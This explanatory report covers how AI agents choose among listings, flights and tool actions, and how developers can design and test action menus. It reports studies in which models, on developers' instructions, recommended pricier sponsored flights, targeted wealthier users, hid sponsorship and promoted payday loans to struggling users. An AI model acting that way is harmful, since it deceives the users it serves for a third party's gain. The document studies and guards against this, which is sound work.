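They first had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass on each listing. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict those decisions from the text, and trained a second copy to predict them without any text. For each listing, the information in the text is

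information = log₂(p_with text / p_without text)

where each p is the probability that the copy gave to GPT-5-mini's actual decision. The researchers balanced the data so that half the decisions were "select", which means that a copy without the text can do no better than 50%. If reading the text raises the probability of the actual decision to 80%, the text holds log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.68 bits. The most it can hold on average is 1 bit, when the decision is certain.

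Older listings averaged 0.645 bits and newer ones 0.788 bits. The increase of 0.143 bits was 40% of the largest possible gain, 0.355 bits. This corresponds to a rise in the typical probability of the actual decision from about 78% to 86%.

This measure also rises when text makes a poor product easier to reject, so a rise does not mean that models select more listings. The study therefore shows that listings have become easier for models to sort, but not that sellers have learned to get models to choose their products.

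Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations. Having GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings added only 0.018 bits, so the growth of AI-assisted writing probably isn't the cause. Drug descriptions, which follow fixed templates, showed no increase. Controlling for price, ratings and reviews lowered the Etsy increase only to 0.117 bits. The timing is also suggestive, with one jump after ChatGPT's release and another rise after ChatGPT gained live web search in October 2024.

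The evidence is observational. All the listings come from a November 2025 snapshot, so the older group contains only listings that had lasted at least three years. The two groups could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to AI, although the measure showed no trend across the half-years before ChatGPT.

People did not seem to benefit from the newer listings. Frey and Ethayarajh asked them to judge the same listings and estimate how predictable their choices were from the text. By these estimates, the newer listings gave people 0.015 bits less information about their choices, a difference that could easily be chance. Self-estimates are a crude substitute for the trained models, but they give no sign that the listings became clearer for everyone.

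### When the developer has a sponsor

Developers can steer an agent more directly, because they write its instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, each model to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

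Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose details suggested a high income and 49% of those who seemed poorer. The recommendations apparently depended partly on how easily the user could afford the extra cost, although richer users got nothing more for the money.

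In ACES, by contrast, a "Sponsored" badge made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. The same commercial fact has opposite effects depending on who reports it. It looks like advertising on a shop's page but like part of the job in the developer's instructions.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, well below the roughly 71% that the original study implied, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name.

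Such rates also depend on software details that papers often leave out. In an early version of the repeat, the model judging the answers ran out of space before giving its judgment, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%.

### What the user can do

When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open-weight models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The table may work because it puts the two prices side by side, or because the request signals that the user wants neutral advice.

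Stated preferences had similarly large effects in the shopping experiments. In ABxLab, telling the agent that the user distrusted experts nearly removed the effect of expert endorsements, while telling it that the user valued experts made it follow the endorsements almost every time. In ACES, an instruction to ignore position and prioritize price made all three models much more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" badge, but some position bias remained.

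Agents seem to let a single statement from the user decide the choice instead of weighing it against other considerations. For example, a user who mentions a tight budget may get the cheapest product even when a slightly more expensive one is far better.

The user can also only influence the choice among options on the menu. A comparison table can't include a cheap flight that the platform left off the shortlist. Nor does it help much when every option is bad. A table of payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, would not show a user with money troubles that they should avoid payday loans. Maier and colleagues told models to promote these lenders and then had a user describe money troubles. By a keyword count, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday loans in all 200 conversations, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of 1,000.

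### Do laws on deceptive interfaces cover agents?

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, forbids online platforms to design or run an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service" or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The article does not clearly cover choices made by an agent.

Article 3 of the Act defines a recipient as a natural or legal person who uses the service. An agent is neither, so misleading an agent is not in itself a breach. The user behind the agent is a person, however, and a page built to mislead the agent arguably manipulates the user through it. One could also argue that the user freely chose to delegate and never saw the interface. The wording supports either reading, so courts would have to choose.

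Even on the broader reading, Article 25 covers only part of the menu. It binds the platform, so it could apply to the order of options and the badges on them, but not to a seller's wording. It would cover a developer's instructions only if the developer also ran the platform and the agent counted as part of its interface. It also does not apply to practices covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, which include most selling to consumers. The usual test under that directive is a practice's effect on the average consumer, who is again a person.

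In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which Wu and colleagues note can include a ranking that looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. A booking assistant that hides its sponsors from the user might well fall under that rule. When the models that Maier and colleagues tested brought up a sponsored flight the user had not asked for, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly about 70% of the time. Disclosure protects users who read the recommendation before deciding, but not those whose agent has already bought the ticket.

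## How should an action set be designed and tested?

An action set should be short, give each action a distinct purpose, describe all actions in the same style, and include explicit actions for asking a question and for passing the case to a person. The developer should then vary the menu while keeping the test cases fixed, and check whether the agent's choices change. Experiments support some of this advice, and the rest is judgement.

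For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent can refund the money, offer store credit, ask the customer a question, or pass the case to a person. The shop refunds faulty items for 30 days. From day 31 to day 90, the agent may give a refund or credit, whichever suits the customer. Claims above $200 go to a person.

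### Which actions to include

Suppose the shop's software also offers two older actions. One duplicates the refund action. The other issues a slow credit, which is worth the same as ordinary credit but arrives five days later.

The developer should merge the two refund actions. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* warns that overlapping tools can distract agents, though it gives no measurements. *Define tools*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, also recommends grouping related operations into one tool, with a parameter that selects the operation. If the shop merged refund and credit this way, the agent would still choose between them, but inside the tool call. Nobody seems to have tested whether that weakens menu effects. Refunds and credits also need different spending limits, so keeping them as separate actions is probably better, though this is a judgement.

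The shop should remove the slow credit from the action set. Ordinary credit dominates it, but a refund does not, because a refund costs the shop more. This makes the slow credit a decoy for ordinary credit, and decoys shifted the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the hiring experiments. The shop loses nothing by removing it, since it is never the best action. A credit for 90% of the price would not be dominated, because it costs the shop less than a full credit, so the shop has to decide whether to offer it.

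Developers can check whether an action is useful by removing it. In *Eta Given Delta* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro investigated software faults with access to system logs, a team chat and a project tracker. Removing the chat and the tracker did not significantly change accuracy, but removing the logs as well clearly lowered it. The chat and tracker may still have helped a little, because each model had only 25 runs per version, too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 40 percentage points. Developers should also not remove an action just because the agent rarely uses it. A shop's agent, for example, may need to pass a case to a person only once in fifty cases, but it still needs a way to do so.

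### Show an action only when it can be used

An agent can't use a tool properly until it has the information the tool needs. For example, a tool that moves a calendar event needs the event's identifier, which a search tool produces. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested a filter that uses a list of what each tool needs and produces. At each step, the filter finds the shortest chain of tools from what the agent knows to the goal, and shows only the next tool in the chain.

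The test had 102 calendar, email and file tasks and 100 made-up tools. The models were Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Pro Preview, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% |
| Every tool the agent could run at that point | 5.7 | 65% |
| Every tool on the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% |
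| Only the next tool | 1 | 99% |

A short list therefore did harm when its tools were selected by keyword. The 99% figure is optimistic because Babu and Iyer gave the filter a correct description of every tool and goal, so the filter had already selected the tool before the model saw the menu. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even when shown all 100 tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku gained the most, rising from 48% to 94%.

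The shop's software can use the same idea by hiding the refund action until it has found the order and confirmed that it qualifies. It should never hide the actions for asking a question and passing the case on, even though the shortest chain of actions to a refund would usually leave them out. Babu and Iyer suggest adding fallback tools when something goes wrong, but always showing these two actions is simpler and doesn't depend on the software detecting the problem.

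OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, also suggests that if the software already knows the order number, the refund action should not require the agent to supply it, so that the agent cannot refund the wrong order.

### Wording the descriptions

A difference in descriptions alone can determine which tool a model chooses. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, adding one sentence that called a tool the most effective for its purpose made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it over seven times as often as an otherwise identical tool. Plainer changes can also affect whether a model calls a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called a tool in 45%, 77% or 92% of graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. Moving the description to another part of the prompt changed some models' call rates by up to 51 percentage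 points.

Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well Claude uses tools, and recommends at least three or four sentences on what each tool does, when to use it and when not to. OpenAI proposes an "intern test", which asks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model has. Neither company says that descriptions should match each other in length and tone, but the experiments on wording suggest it. A simple way to achieve this is to answer the same questions for every action:

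| Action | Use it when | Do not use it when |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The item is faulty and at most 30 days old, or up to 90 days old if a refund suits the customer better | The claim exceeds $200 |
| Credit | The item is faulty, 31 to 90 days old, and credit suits the customer better | The customer has asked for the money back |
| Ask | A missing fact would change the decision | The order record contains the answer |
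| Pass to a person | Records conflict, a necessary tool fails, or the claim exceeds $200 | The policy already gives an answer, even if the answer is no |

Parameter names need the same care. Anthropic recommends "user_id" over the vaguer "user". A name should also match the information the agent has, as the "recipient_id" test by Li and colleagues showed. Anthropic also found that whether the service's name came at the start or the end of a tool's name affected its test results, and that the effect varied by model.

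Anthropic and OpenAI differ on the value of example tool calls. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that examples raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90% in internal tests. OpenAI warns that examples may hurt the performance of reasoning models. A refund action with no parameters has little need for examples.

### Choosing the default

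A developer sets two kinds of default. The first is whether the agent must call a tool. In Anthropic's system, the standard setting, "auto", lets the model decide, while "any" forces it to call a tool. Forcing a call would not suit the shop, because some customers need only an explanation. According to Anthropic, a forced call also skips the model's reasoning, and several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject the setting.

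The other default is what happens to the customer if the agent reaches no decision. The shop should choose something it can easily reverse, such as keeping the case open and queuing it for a person. It should not preselect credit just because credit is cheaper. Many agents readily accept defaults, so preselecting it could settle most cases between day 31 and day 90, when the agent is supposed to consider what suits the customer. No experiment has compared these defaults in customer service, so this advice rests on judgement.

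### Asking and handing over

Listing a way out reduced misconduct in Gomez's coding experiment, and there are practical reasons to list asking the user a question as an action too. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes how the developers of Claude Code first let the model attach questions to its plans, which confused it. They then told it to write questions in a special format, but it did not do so reliably. Finally, they added a separate tool that shows the user a question and pauses the work until the user answers. They say the tool worked well but give no figures.

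Adding the tool does not teach an agent when to use it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five important facts in each of 300 database and coding tasks. An agent could recover each fact by asking a simulated colleague a relevant question. The table covers the 150 database tasks and counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

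| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts recovered | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The models solved 67% to 85% of the coding tasks when they had all the facts and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for missing ones. The scoring made the drop steeper because an agent needed every missing fact to pass. If each recovery were independent, an agent that recovers 61% of facts would recover all four in a task 14% of the time. But the low share of facts recovered shows that the agents often did not notice what they were missing.

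Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score:

score = 2 × relevance × recovery / (relevance + recovery)

An agent that asks 50 questions to recover four of five facts has 80% recovery but only 8% relevance, for a score of 14.5%. The shop needs a measure like this too, because customers resent needless questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other.

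Letting an agent ask more clarifying questions may help only up to a point. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), allowing a moderate number of questions raised the average success rate from about 15% to over 21%. When more were allowed, the rate levelled off or fell, most clearly in airline tasks.

Agents can also transfer customers to a person too readily. In a retail case from *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), an agent correctly explained why it could not move a PayPal refund to a gift card, then transferred the customer anyway. In *XYEval* (2026), an airline agent identified that it could not refund a completed flight but gave in when the customer demanded a supervisor. If a company wants to honour such demands, its policy should state this, because otherwise only angry customers will reach a person.

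A "none of these" option may also work less well on a long list. In *ZeroPoint* (2026), a small decision model could give an "empty answer" when no option fitted. When no option was correct, the listed options together outweighed the empty answer in 6% of requests with 20 options and 74% of requests with 150.

### What if there are hundreds of tools?

Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend loading most tools only when the agent needs them. The developer describes every tool but marks most as deferred. The model starts with a search tool and a few others. When it searches, the software adds the matching descriptions to the prompt, and the model calls one of those tools.

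| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available at the start | The three to five used most | Fewer than 20, as "a soft suggestion" |
| When to defer tools | Ten or more tools, or over 10,000 tokens of descriptions | Many functions, or functions that agents rarely use |
| Grouping | Names that start with the service | Groups of fewer than ten functions |
| Reported gain in accuracy | 9 to 25 points | None given |

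According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude gets worse at choosing tools once it has 30 to 50 of them. Anthropic's agent toolkit now defers tool loading by default, with some exceptions, according to Anthropic's *Tool search*. OpenAI's *Tool search* notes that searching adds a step and works only if it finds the right tool. The guide advises developers to compare completed tasks, token use and speed on typical requests.

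In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool collections, deferred loading raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The newer model gained less because it had fewer errors to remove, but the share of errors removed was similar, at 49% for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and Anthropic does not say how many tasks it used. In its example with more than 50 tools, deferred loading cut the initial prompt from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

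These gains seem to conflict with Babu and Iyer's finding that keyword shortlists did worse than showing everything. One likely reason for the difference is that Claude writes its own search and can search again, while the keyword filter allowed no second search.

The shop's agent has only four actions, so it doesn't need a search step. If the shop later adds 60 tools for deliveries and accounts, the original four should stay loaded, because an agent that has to search for a way to reach a person may not run the search.

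### A test for menu effects

The test compares the agent's choices on the four-action menu with its choices after one more action joins it.

1. Collect the cases, and write down the acceptable actions for each one before running anything. Most cases should be close calls, such as a 45-day-old kettle, because a small shift shows up there first.
2. Run every case on the base menu.
3. Run every case again on five longer menus, each with one added action.
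4. Vary the order. Each action should appear equally often in each position, and the original four should keep the same relative order when the two menus are compared on a given case.
5. Run the base menu a second time to measure noise.
6. Compare the shift on each longer menu with the difference between the two base runs.

| Kind of option | Added action | Expected result without a menu effect |
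|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Change newsletter settings | No change |
| Similar | Email a gift card | Credit may lose choices to it, but refunds should not |
| Duplicate | A second refund action with different wording | The two refund actions together keep the original share |
| Dominated | Slow credit | Nobody gets it, and credit gains nothing |
| Extreme | Refund plus $50, reserved for injuries | No change, since no case involves an injury |

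The last option makes the ordinary refund the middle choice between credit and something more generous, so it tests for a compromise effect.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* offers a good procedure to follow. It fixed the model version, mixed all the menus into one shuffled run, and repeated the base menu at the end to check whether the hosted model had changed during the test. Varying the order of the options becomes more important as the list grows. When Song and colleagues reordered the options in legal questions, Jev changed its answer on about 21% of questions with four options and on 68% to 74% of those with 32.

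The test cases should include some where the agent is right to stop. Liu and colleagues distinguish several kinds, including tasks that no available tool can do, tasks where a necessary tool keeps failing, and tasks where the records contradict each other. They don't count an agent as stopping if it picks one record without saying so and carries on. Anthropic recommends testing on realistic tasks that take several steps, and holding some back until the tools are finished so that the developer doesn't tune the tool descriptions to the test.

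### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the agent gives credit in 50% of cases, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 60%. The usual formula for comparing two separate groups of cases is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change. Here n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 independent cases per menu. A rise to 55% would need about 1,560 cases, and a rise to 70% about 90.

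Using the same cases on both menus can lower the number of cases needed. If adding the slow credit moves 15% of cases towards credit and 5% away from it, about 155 cases are enough. But if the agent's choices are nearly random from one run to the next, the test still needs almost 400, so 385 is a sensible number to plan for. Testing five added options gives five chances of a false alarm. Testing each at the 1% level corrects for this and raises the number of cases from 385 to about 573.

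Running one case many times does not replace new cases. If N runs consist of m runs of each case, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent cases, where r is the correlation between runs of the same case. Forty complaints with ten runs each give 400 runs. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 73 cases, and if the agent always repeats itself, they are worth 40. With only nine problems, Gomez describes the evidence that the coding result extends to other problems as suggestive. The 102 tasks that Babu and Iyer used are variations on nine patterns. In the same way, twenty rewordings of the kettle complaint are closer to one case than to twenty.

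If the test finds a shift, the developer can first remove the added action or make the actions' wording more uniform. Asking a separate yes/no question about each action makes the choice less dependent on the menu but can reduce accuracy. Filtering the actions and then picking one at random is suitable only when the remaining actions are equally good, and a refund and a credit usually are not. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

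### Training for consistency

A developer might prefer to train the inconsistency away. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties that a program can calculate from the model's answers alone, without human labels. The penalties are based on theorems showing that choices satisfy certain conditions if and only if some consistent set of beliefs or goals could explain them. A penalty of zero therefore means that no other test of the same answers could find an inconsistency of that kind.

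One penalty applies to inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a parcel will arrive tomorrow and a 50% chance that it won't. Someone who bets 50 cents against each statement at the model's own odds makes 5 cents whether or not the parcel arrives. The penalty is this guaranteed profit per dollar staked, or 0.05.

Another concerns purchases. Suppose an agent has $80 to spend on coffee and tea. When coffee costs $20 a box and tea $10, it buys four boxes of coffee. When the prices are reversed, it buys four boxes of tea. Each time, the other purchase would have cost only $40, so an agent with stable preferences that prefers more to less would not make both choices. The standard index is the largest fraction of the budget at which the contradiction disappears. Here the index is 0.5, so the penalty, which is one minus the index, is also 0.5.

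A third penalty applies to investments whose payoffs depend on uncertain events. It tests whether one set of beliefs and one attitude to money can explain all the choices. Andrews found no such test of language models in the literature.

*Revealed Rationality* has proofs but no experiments, and the evidence it cites is mixed. In a 2023 study, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on the purchase index, higher than people did, but the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A 2025 study found that giving models an expert role made their purchases less consistent, so testing a model without its customer service instructions could be misleading. Several other studies used training to make models' probabilities more consistent. In one, training on the outcomes of forecasts improved consistency even though that was not the goal.

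The proposal covers some menu changes, such as price changes that alter what the agent can afford. Andrews also counts inconsistent answers to a reworded or reordered problem as a violation. The proposal does not test adding an option to a list, so it would not directly detect a decoy effect. Buchanan and Foster did penalise inconsistent choices after that kind of change when they trained Llama 3.1 8B, and the model became more consistent on similar menus. The shop could write its own penalty from property alpha, but should apply it only where the added action carries no information about the case. Otherwise the penalty would train the agent to ignore useful evidence, such as the snails on the diner's menu.

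### Why a consistent agent can still choose badly

An agent can pass every consistency test and still make the wrong choice. Suppose the shop's agent always gives credit, whatever the customer says. Its choices fit a fixed ranking with credit at the top, and they stay the same when any of the five extra actions is added or when the actions are reordered or described differently. Yet the agent refuses a refund to a customer whose kettle arrived broken.

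Andrews makes the same point about beliefs and goals, which "could be terrible" even if they are perfectly coherent. A consistency penalty rewards an agent for sticking to one standard, but it doesn't measure whether that standard is the customer's, the shop's or a mistake. Used alone, it could make an agent worse, since an agent can easily stop responding to the menu by ignoring the details of a case.

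The test therefore has to measure how often the agent chooses correctly, as well as how much its choices shift when the menu changes. An agent that is right in 90% of cases and shifts by 5 points when the slow credit appears serves customers better than one that is right in 60% of cases and never shifts.
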